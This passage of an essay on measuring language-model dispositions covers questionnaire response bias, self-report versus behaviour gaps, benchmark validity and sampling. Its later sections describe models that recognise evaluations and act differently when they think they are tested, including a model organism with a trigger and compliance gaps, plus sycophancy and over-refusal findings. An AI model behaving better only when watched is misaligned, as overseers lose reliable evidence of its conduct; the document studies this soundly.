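| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The base models, which have had no instruction tuning, fail the tests of both agreement and separation. GPT-3.5 Turbo passes only the test of agreement. Its measures of different traits correlate at about 0.56, so much of the agreement between its scores on the two questionnaires isn't specific to any trait.

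The two questionnaires differ in length and underlying theory, but they barely count as different methods, because both ask how well a sentence describes the respondent on a five-point scale. Agreement between them is therefore closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Each simulated respondent also kept the same instruction and scale wording throughout, so wording that pushed answers upwards on one questionnaire would have done so on the other. The researchers also compared the IPIP-NEO with 11 other tests, which covered characteristics such as aggression and creativity, but those were questionnaires too.

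All the variation in each matrix came from the prompts. As with the assigned characters in *Stable Personas*, GPT-4o's 0.90 therefore shows that it follows the prompts consistently. It doesn't measure how GPT-4o differs from Llama 2 or from its successor.

### Items that point in opposite directions

To compare models with each other, a researcher has to treat each model as one respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, using 56 instruction-tuned models and 29 instruments, each a scale or task for one trait. Five were the trait scales of the IPIP-NEO. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through either questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They gave the models each item in a new conversation at temperature 0, and compared the results with existing data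 from 20,993 people for the IPIP-NEO and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

Their main test depends on the *keying* of the items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, as "I worry about things" does for neuroticism. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less of it. Meyer and colleagues write a response as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. θ is the respondent's trait, b is their response bias, and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

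forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Suppose one model has a trait level of 4 and no bias. Its forward average is 4 and its reverse average is 2. Another model is at the midpoint of the trait but has a bias of +1, so both its averages are 4. A questionnaire with only forward items would give the two models the same score.

The same equations show what happens across many models. The constant 2m doesn't affect a covariance, so

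Cov(forward, reverse) = Cov(θ + b, b − θ) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

The two terms that involve both θ and b cancel. If models differ mostly in the trait, the correlation between forward and reverse averages is negative, because a worried model agrees with the forward items and disagrees with the reverse ones. If they differ mostly in bias, it is positive. When θ and b are uncorrelated, both averages have variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b), so the correlation is

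ρ = [σ²(b) − σ²(θ)] / [σ²(b) + σ²(θ)]

Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias, (1 + ρ)/2.

| Trait | ρ, 56 models | ρ, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By this formula, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations are 0.55 to 0.74, which still gives a bias share of roughly 78% to 87%.

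Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between model size and the size of the bias was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. A claim about a current commercial assistant should therefore not rely on the 81% to 90% figures, which come mostly from open models.

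Response bias can also make an instrument look reliable. In the models, instruments with hardly any reverse-keyed items had an average correlation between items of 0.61, and their Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was close to zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. Meyer and colleagues tried ten ways of presenting the items, and the relationship held under all of them. Misreading words such as "not" doesn't explain the bias either, since leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the results for the five personality traits.

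Like a generalizability coefficient, the bias share depends on how much the models differ in the trait, so a high share doesn't prove that any of them lacks it. But in these data, the models mostly scored near the midpoint of every trait, so the questionnaire didn't show a strong shared character.

### What balanced keying fixes

Before averaging a scale, researchers reverse the responses to the reverse-keyed items, which turns 2m − θ + b into θ − b. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the scale score is

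θ + (1 − 2p)b

If a scale has no reversed items, its score contains all of the bias. The neuroticism scale has 27 reversed items out of 60, so most of the bias cancels and only a tenth remains in the score. The variance due to bias depends on the square of that fraction, so bias would make up about 5% of the variance in full-scale scores, compared with 84% for the forward items alone. The IPIP-NEO's scores are therefore much less contaminated than the headline figure suggests, but their weakness is that they vary little once the bias has cancelled.

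Keying matters even more for claims about change. Suppose an update doesn't change how much a model flatters but raises its agreement with every statement by half a point. A flattery questionnaire with only forward items would show an increase of 0.5 on every occasion and with every rater, while a balanced questionnaire would show no change.

Behavioural tasks need the same protection. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will look risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias affected the tasks as well as the questionnaires.

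The cause of the bias is unknown. Training models to please users might explain why some agreed too readily, but not why others disagreed too readily. Each model's bias was fairly stable, more so within one type of instrument than between types.

### What models report and what they do

A balanced questionnaire still only measures how a model describes itself. Most questionnaires written for people also contain items such as "I like to go to parties", which hardly apply to a language model. If a model's answers don't predict its behaviour, that may be because the questionnaire asked about the wrong traits.

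*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) removed that explanation by using 300 items written about things assistants do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, produced five traits with alphas of 0.93 or higher. Some items were about sycophantic agreement, but sycophancy didn't form a separate factor.

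Each model also responded five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, for a total of 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five traits, and three language models judged all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
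| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The people and the judges rated responses to the same prompts on the same statements, so they aren't fully independent methods. Their agreement still shows that the models behaved differently in ways that observers could recognise. The self-reports mostly failed to predict those differences. Their average correlation here is 0.09, lower than the 0.28 between the questionnaire and scored conversations in the invented matrix of flattery and caution.

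The most informative disagreement between methods is over guardedness, the trait closest to caution. Human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait, and they agreed most strongly with the judges' ratings, but models' descriptions of their own caution did not predict them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

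Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low correlations. Given the reliability of those ratings, even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them only at about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. After correcting for unreliability, four of the five correlations are still between −0.18 and 0.26. With 25 models, each correlation is imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16. The interval for the average correlation, −0.07 to 0.18, rules out a moderate overall relationship.

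Verbosity is a partial exception, though its interval also includes zero. But models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably longer responses (r = 0.12). The judges seem to have treated verbosity largely as length, since their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings.

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with the language-model judges than with the people. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but it suggests that checking a questionnaire only against language models can be misleading. A researcher who did that here would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras found that adjusting for length and formatting didn't remove the agreement, so the self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect some other idea of what a good assistant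 is like.

Within the questionnaire, changing the item format was also enough to change the models' ranking, as it was with Hung's preference instruments. Sixty of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four possible actions. The models' scores on these items were unrelated to their scores on direct statements about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

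*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a questionnaire at least identifies a model's strongest traits. It ranks ten values and five personality traits within each of eight open models, once from questionnaires and once from the probabilities that the models assigned to responses.

The responses came from a dataset of 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prewritten responses. An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely each response matched their own thinking. A response counted as expressing a value if people who identified with the response tended to score high on that value. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to write each response, then averaged the log-probabilities for every value and trait.

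Rankings from two values questionnaires correlated at 0.74, and rankings from two personality questionnaires at 0.77. Rankings from response probabilities correlated at only 0.28 to 0.31 with the values questionnaires and 0.11 to 0.26 with the personality ones. The comparison is slightly unfair because one questionnaire in each pair is a shortened version of the other, so their agreement is close to a measure of retest reliability. A ranking of five traits is also very coarse, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. But the gap in agreement remained significant after adjustment for the length of the responses, which strongly affects their probability.

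Among people held out of the analysis, questionnaire scores predicted which responses they would identify with, so the questionnaires and the responses are at least partly about the same things. But those people were rating responses, and might not have written such responses themselves.

Song and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for why models' questionnaire answers look so consistent. The items often make it obvious which trait they measure, and a model that recognises the trait can give matching answers. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent.

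*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares 18 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour on tasks from psychology. Training to follow instructions made the self-descriptions more stable and more socially desirable. But they rarely predicted behaviour, and where they did, the relationship was often the opposite of the one found in people. Giving a model a personality in the prompt changed its self-description a lot but its behaviour much less. According to the paper, a model can therefore appear to have a coherent personality even if its self-description doesn't reliably predict what it does.

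In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry at Google matched the questionnaire and the behavioural test as closely as possible. They rewrote questionnaire statements as tendencies in giving advice, then turned each one into scenarios in which a user could take either of two actions, one that fits the trait and one that goes against it. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and a judge model classified which action each response recommended.

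The models tended to describe themselves as unimpulsive but to recommend impulsive actions. Alone, this contrast is weak evidence that the two methods disagree, because the midpoint of an agreement scale needn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. The scenarios might also have made acting quickly look attractive. Comparing the models with people gives stronger evidence. In scenarios where most human participants agreed on what to do, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models sometimes recommended grabbing an opportunity when people would have checked the practical details first. But advice is only one kind of behaviour, and a model that recommends haste to a user might be careful when it acts for itself.

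### Asking about the exact behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier *The Personality Illusion*, argues that broad personality traits had been an unfair test. In people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to perform that behaviour correlates at about 0.47. The paper therefore compares the Big Five with items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes towards that action. For example, an item might ask whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in one card game, rather than whether they are a cautious person.

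The study covers 11 models and four tasks. A card game measures risk-taking. The sycophancy task exposes the model to social pressure, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The honesty task tests whether the model's confidence is appropriate, and a version of the Implicit Association Test measures stereotyped associations. For each model and task, the researchers varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposing policies the questionnaire described. This gave them about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour, which they correlated within each model.

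| Task | Questionnaire in the same conversation | Questionnaire in a separate conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, items matched to the behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with it on the first three tasks. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. The match between the question and the behaviour matters, and overly broad questions may partly explain some of the earlier failures.

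The sycophancy result shows how misleading a shared conversation can be. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar (r = 0.59), but their behaviour in the two settings was uncorrelated (r = −0.02). The questionnaire had apparently worked as a weak instruction. For example, a model that had just read about a policy of resisting pressure tended to endorse the policy and then follow it. Users don't normally give their assistant a sycophancy questionnaire first, so the correlation of 0.47 would not help predict how the assistant will treat them.

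Honesty held up much better, but when the tasks were combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning characters to the models made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the relationship with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

The implicit-bias correlation is stable but negative, meaning that a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They may be right, but a theory compatible with a positive correlation on three tasks and a negative one on the fourth is harder to refute. The sign also matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model's stated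 intentions as a safety check.

Human studies usually measure intentions well before the behaviour, so the correlations from separate conversations are the fairer comparison with the human figure of 0.47. All of these correlations come from different settings of one fixed version, so even the 0.53 for honesty doesn't show whether a model's stated attitude would change with its behaviour after an update. To find out, a researcher would have to compare changes in the two across many pairs of versions.

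### Benchmarks with the same name

Developers describe a model's dispositions with benchmarks more often than with questionnaires, and two benchmarks for the same concept can serve as two methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, excluded eight that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest rank the models.

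Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, usually agreed, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities, such as knowledge, probably because the strongest models are good at most things. Rankings from two safety benchmarks for the same trait, whether bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often had near-zero or negative correlations. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several separate tendencies.

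Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, but its accuracy scores rank models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly. An update that improved a model's reasoning could therefore raise its BBQ accuracy and look like a reduction in bias.

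The scoring format had a large effect too. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by a judge model, had a coefficient of 0.275, while sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared. These benchmarks weren't designed to cover every concept in every format, so the regression can't fully separate the effects of format and concept. Still, this is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about, in which scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

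In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic approach. They represent a model's responses as points in a space and define nine measures as distances or spreads between the points, including how far the responses move when someone rephrases the prompt. The paper contains definitions and formulas but no measurements of models, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that different methods agree. What they call a multitrait-multimethod matrix also assigns separate methods to each trait. Rephrasing, for example, appears only under instability. To detect method variance, researchers would need to measure several traits with the same methods.

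The evidence for caution is better than for most dispositions, provided that researchers measure what models do. Refusal benchmarks score models higher for refusing harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks score them higher for helping with harmless requests that look suspicious. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues treat this as a sign that the benchmarks measure two different concepts. But we would also expect this pattern if both scores depended on a single disposition, a general readiness to refuse, that raises one score and lowers the other.

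Testing a model on both harmful and harmless requests can separate a change in caution from a change in judgement. Suppose an old version refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If the new version refuses 90% and 20%, it has become more cautious about everything and no better at telling the requests apart. If it instead refuses 90% and 5%, it has become better at telling them apart, and its overall readiness to refuse has hardly changed. A benchmark of harmful requests alone would give the same score in both cases.

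## Which assumptions of human testing fail for models?

Psychologists can usually recruit people in large numbers and treat them as unrelated, as the formulas of generalizability theory and the multitrait-multimethod design require. The formulas also depend on assumptions about the questions, the situations and any missing answers. Many of these assumptions are doubtful even for people, but language models violate them in different ways, which often require different corrections to the analysis.

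### Models as a sample

The model component, σ²(M), describes how much the models in a population differ. A G study estimates it by treating the tested models as independent draws from that population. Nobody has defined a population of language models, so researchers test the ones they have access to. Many of these models come from the same few developers, started from the same base weights, or were trained on much of the same web text.

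*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined collections of 349, 71 and 20 models and found that two models often agree even when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes, and between more accurate models. Known ancestry doesn't explain all of this agreement. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no public statement that the two models are related.

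Some other evidence that models share errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happened, even random, independent forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors that correlate at 0.80. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions, which is too few to settle whether models share errors.

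These studies are about knowledge and forecasting, and models that make the same mistakes in chemistry may still differ in how much they flatter. But if related models have similar dispositions, the coefficients depend on which models the researcher includes. When the average correlation between pairs of models is ρ̄, the expected variance among them is σ²(M)(1 − ρ̄). The table applies this formula to the twenty-prompt flattery study, with a relative error variance of 0.04. It assumes a correlation of 0.80 within a family and zero between families.

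| Ten models | Expected model component | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Two families of five | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| One family | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The test is equally precise in all three rows, although related models probably also respond alike to particular prompts, which would reduce the error somewhat. The same dependence appears in real data. Noël's coefficient for model families rose from almost zero to 0.640 when he added three small models.

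Linguists have a similar problem when they compare languages, because related languages such as Spanish and Italian are not independent observations. They can add a family effect to the linear model, but according to *Computational Typology* (2025), this captures only part of the dependence because it leaves out the structure within families. Phylogenetic methods instead use a family tree, so that the expected similarity of two languages depends on how recently they separated. A researcher could do this for open models whose developers say which base weights they used. But a tree would miss similarities between unrelated models that come from shared training data, and outsiders could not draw one for many commercial models.

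A researcher comparing two versions of one assistant doesn't need a population of models, because her claim is only about those two versions. She does need one if she concludes that updates generally make assistants more flattering. Ten updates from one developer are much weaker evidence for that conclusion than ten from different developers.

### What counts as one subject

The subject of a test is obvious when testing people, but for a language model it could be the weights, one running instance (the weights plus everything in a particular conversation) or a persona (a character the model is prompted to play). The choice determines which differences belong to σ²(M) and which count as error.

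In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary or a population from which each call draws an individual. Earlier studies had assumed one or the other. Lin argues that a model is neither, so researchers can't simply borrow statistical methods designed for either.

Suppose a researcher calls one model 1,000 times on one prompt and analyses the responses as if they came from 1,000 participants. With the residual component of 0.50 from the flattery study, the standard error of the average is √(0.50/1,000), or 0.02 points, which is correct for a claim about this model on this prompt. For a claim about the model's flattery in general, the prompt and interaction components also count as error, and the standard error is √(0.20 + 0.30 + 0.0005) = 0.71, more than thirty times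 as large.

Many researchers use personas to create the variation needed to compute correlations. Sühr and colleagues found that without personas, or some other forced difference between runs, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis. But Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that the variation from their prompts wasn't random enough to substitute for differences between individuals, so they did not use a conventional factor analysis as a validity check.

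The software around a model can affect its test scores as much as a persona does. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a personality questionnaire directly and through two agent scaffolds, AutoGen and CAMEL. When the model was questioned directly, telling it that it was in a particular place, such as a bar or a workplace, typically lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. Through AutoGen, the score fell by nearly 20 points for several of the places. These results show a large interaction between scaffold and place within one subject if the subject is the weights, but if the subject is the whole system, AutoGen and CAMEL are separate subjects that share weights.

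Either analysis can be right, depending on the claim. If the claim is about a durable change, the object of measurement is the model version, and personas and scaffolds are facets. Their interactions with the version count as error unless the claim is about a particular persona or scaffold.

### Differences between models and variation within one

In psychology, Peter Molenaar has argued for decades that it is usually wrong to infer how two tendencies are related within each person from a correlation across people. The same inference is often made about AI models from correlations across models.

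Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, explains the argument with Raymond Cattell's data box, a cube of scores whose sides are persons, variables and occasions. A researcher can take a slice with many persons on one occasion, or a slice with one person on many occasions. A correlation in the first slice describes how people differ, and a correlation in the second describes how one person varies. They are guaranteed to agree only if the process is *ergodic*. For normally distributed scores, this requires two conditions:

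- **Stationarity.** The averages, the variances and the dependence between successive scores stay the same over time.
- **Homogeneity.** Every subject follows exactly the same model. In a factor analysis, that means the same number of factors, the same loadings and the same error variances.

Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give an invented example in which everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. Drinking and anxiety are therefore negatively correlated within each person and positively correlated between people, and both correlations are correct. Within-person and between-person correlations can also differ in real data. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which fear and avoidance were always positively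 correlated between people. But within some individuals the two were uncorrelated, and a few people were apparently more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

To see why one slice can't determine the other, write a model's flattery and caution on one prompt as

flattery = A + u, caution = B + v

A and B are the model's averages, while u and v are its deviations on that prompt. The correlation between models depends on the covariance of A and B, and the correlation within a model depends on the covariance of u and v. The equations allow these covariances to vary independently, so models with high average flattery could also have high average caution, even if each model's most flattering responses were its least cautious.

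A fixed version of a model meets the first condition better than a person does, because it doesn't learn or age between conversations. The second condition is much less plausible. For example, Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports and behaviour were clearly related in only two of 11 models when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation.

The five traits that Contreras found in 25 models should therefore be read as describing how those models differ from each other. When Contreras averaged each model's repeated answers and reran the factor analysis on the 25 averages, the five factors were almost unchanged. This is good evidence that noise within models didn't produce the factors, but it doesn't show that responsiveness and guardedness are separate dimensions of variation within any one model.

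Molenaar proposes analysing each subject separately and then looking for what the results have in common. With people, this takes months of diaries, whereas a researcher can give one version of a model a thousand prompts in an afternoon. But models also change when they are updated, which adds a third kind of variation to the differences between models and between one model's responses. Even if flattery and caution are positively correlated in both of those, retraining a model to flatter less might not make it less cautious. To find out whether the two traits change together, a researcher would have to measure both before and after many updates.

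### No list of prompts to sample from

Loevinger objected that nobody can list the population that test items supposedly come from, and this creates a practical problem when the items are prompts. Without such a list, the prompts in a study usually overrepresent whatever the researchers found interesting, and using more of them doesn't reduce the resulting error.

Suppose a model version scores 5 for flattery when users share creative work and 2 otherwise. If half of a researcher's prompts share creative work, compared with a tenth of real conversations, her average will be close to 3.5, while the users' average is 2.3. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions will only make her estimate of 3.5 more precise. Similarly, an update that raises flattery by one point only for creative work will raise the study's average by 0.5 but the users' average by 0.1.

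A researcher who knows the real proportions can weight each type of prompt accordingly. Developers can estimate these proportions from their own traffic, but outsiders usually rely on conversations that users chose to publish. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 333 such transcripts from several public sources, but they consider the collection unlikely to match any provider's real traffic.

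Real conversations also contain another model's responses. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether transcripts from six models came from a test or from ordinary use. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use, and the model that had written a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in these judgements. This share stayed roughly the same even when the last nine messages were replaced, which goes further than the suggested fix of having the model under test rewrite only the last response. A flattery study that continues old conversations could have the same hidden facet, because a version might respond differently after nine turns of another model's praise.

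Published questionnaires raise a separate sampling problem, because their items may be in the training data. Lin describes studies in which models answered familiar inventories consistently, and others in which their answers became inconsistent when the wording was less familiar. New items are therefore not exchangeable with old ones, and a later version may have been trained on more of the test than an earlier one. Writing new prompts and giving them to both versions removes the later version's advantage.

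### Dispositions that appear only in some situations

The formula for relative error treats the interaction between model and prompt as a nuisance. Personality psychologists argued about the equivalent term for people in the person-situation debate. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behaviour changes so much between situations that broad traits predict it poorly. William Fleeson later described a trait as a distribution of behaviour. A person may be talkative at lunch and silent in a meeting, but the average and spread of their talkativeness over a few weeks can be quite stable. Harry and Feng credit this finding with helping to resolve the debate.

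Mischel's later work treated the pattern of a person's behaviour across situations as part of their personality. One child may be reliably aggressive towards other children and meek towards adults, while another does the reverse. Their average aggression could be identical, and only the interaction between person and situation would distinguish them.

It is hard to measure how much of human behaviour varies in this way. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated psychological profiles from three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users. They attribute 72% to 74% of the variance to differences within a person. But with only one post per user in each community, they can't separate a real response to the situation from measurement error. Their two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait, so much of this within-person variance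 may be error. Harry and colleagues suggest that the methods are calibrated differently, but a different zero point or unit wouldn't change the correlation.

For models, a disposition might depend entirely on a trigger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses models trained to produce a harmless marker only when they judge that they are being tested. It also describes an earlier model that adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Averaged across both settings, this model looks like one that uses type hints occasionally.

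A strong but isolated trigger would barely change the results of the analysis of variance. Suppose that one of the ten models in the flattery study scores four points higher than expected on one of the twenty prompts. Its average rises by 4/20 = 0.20 points, less than the 0.22 standard error of a model's level. The estimated interaction rises by 4²/(10 × 20) = 0.08, from 0.30 to 0.38, which wouldn't look suspicious without the first figure for comparison. If the trigger occurs in only one prompt in a thousand, 98% of random sets of twenty prompts won't include it at all.

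A behaviour can also be rare without depending on a trigger. If a model gives a harmful response to an ordinary prompt once in a thousand calls, a test of 500 calls has a 61% chance of missing it. More calls will eventually reveal it, but they won't reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger missing from the prompt.

Researchers who suspect a particular trigger can make it a fixed facet and give both versions every prompt with and without it. For example, they could test whether an assistant flatters more when the user claims to have written the draft. The claim is then about a conditional disposition, and the interaction that would have been error becomes the result. If the trigger is unknown, researchers have to search for prompts that produce the behaviour and report the worst cases alongside the average. Because these prompts are not a random sample, they show what a version can do but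 not how often users will see it.

Evidence that ordinary models shift with the situation comes mostly from questionnaires. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion scores barely changed across repeated tests under neutral conditions, but rose by up to 10 points when the prompt placed the model in a vehicle or on a campus. The model may only have been following an instruction to imagine being somewhere else, but the results still show that a stable baseline doesn't imply stable answers in other contexts.

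### Repeated calls and temperature zero

When a person retakes a test after a month, the scores differ because of mood, memory and circumstances as well as chance. Two calls to a model a second apart usually differ only because of chance in decoding, the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities.

At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most probable option, so repeated calls agree almost perfectly. But testing at temperature zero is no better than averaging unlimited calls on one prompt, which gives an Eρ² of only 0.40 in the invented study. Lin adds that the setting with the highest reliability may also be the least like ordinary use.

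Testing at temperature zero can also distort the apparent size of a change. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a poem deserves a prize, and an update raises its probability of saying yes from 45% to 55%. At temperature zero, its answer changes from always no to always yes. If another update raises the probability to 95%, the answer doesn't change, although users at a normal temperature would notice the second update far more than the first.

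Testing a model repeatedly can show stability only across the conditions that vary between tests. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable when tested every two weeks over about four months and two model versions. Prompts that assigned a character still shifted the same model's scores, so stable results with one prompt don't establish stability across prompts.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes describing a model's trait as a distribution, with a variance as well as an average. The variances it reports range from 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness on one scale to 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism on another. The usual G study pools such values into one σ²(e), which would make GPT-4o look less consistent than it is and Llama more consistent. Researchers should estimate the variance separately for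 each version, at the temperature people actually use. Comparing only averages would miss a change in the assistant's behaviour if an update left average flattery at 3 but made scores of 1 and 5 common.

### Models that recognise a test

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and psychologists try to limit this effect or disguise the observation. Every score in the study comes from a test, so being tested is a hidden facet, and the linear model has no term for its effect.

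Language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Li and colleagues asked 12 models which of the two each transcript came from. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

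Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognize a test. The model might not consider this unless asked, and it might not act differently if it did. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness is a collection of partly related phenomena, not a single property that a model has or lacks.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap (a difference in how often a model complies with requests when it seems to be observed and when it does not) above 1%. Another study found that awareness stated in a model's reasoning had limited effect on what it did. But *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which such reasoning reduced covert actions, and removing it could increase them.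 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

Even a modest reaction can distort a comparison of versions if the newer one recognises more tests. Suppose both versions flatter in 10% of conversations that they recognise as tests and in 40% of all others. The old version recognises 30% of the researcher's tests and the new one recognises 80%. The measured rates are

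old: 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 40% = 31%

new: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 40% = 16%

Flattery seems to have halved, judging by the test results, but both versions still flatter at a rate of 40% in ordinary conversations with users. Using the same prompts for both versions, or adding more prompts of the same kind, wouldn't remove this error, because being tested affects the two versions differently.

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by adapting real conversations, or give both versions the same requests with and without obvious signs of a test. If the versions differ by the same amount with and without those signs, recognition is a less likely explanation for the difference. If the weights are open, researchers can also alter the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether behaviour changes. None of these methods guarantees that the model treats a test as ordinary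 use. Comparing the results with scored samples of real conversations would be a more direct check, but usually only the developer can do this.

### Refusals

The standard formulas require a score for every model on every prompt, or else any missing scores must be *missing at random*: given the observed data, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Refusals rarely meet this condition, because models refuse some kinds of request much more than others. Hung's preference study lost three of its eight models to incomplete data, partly because of refusals.

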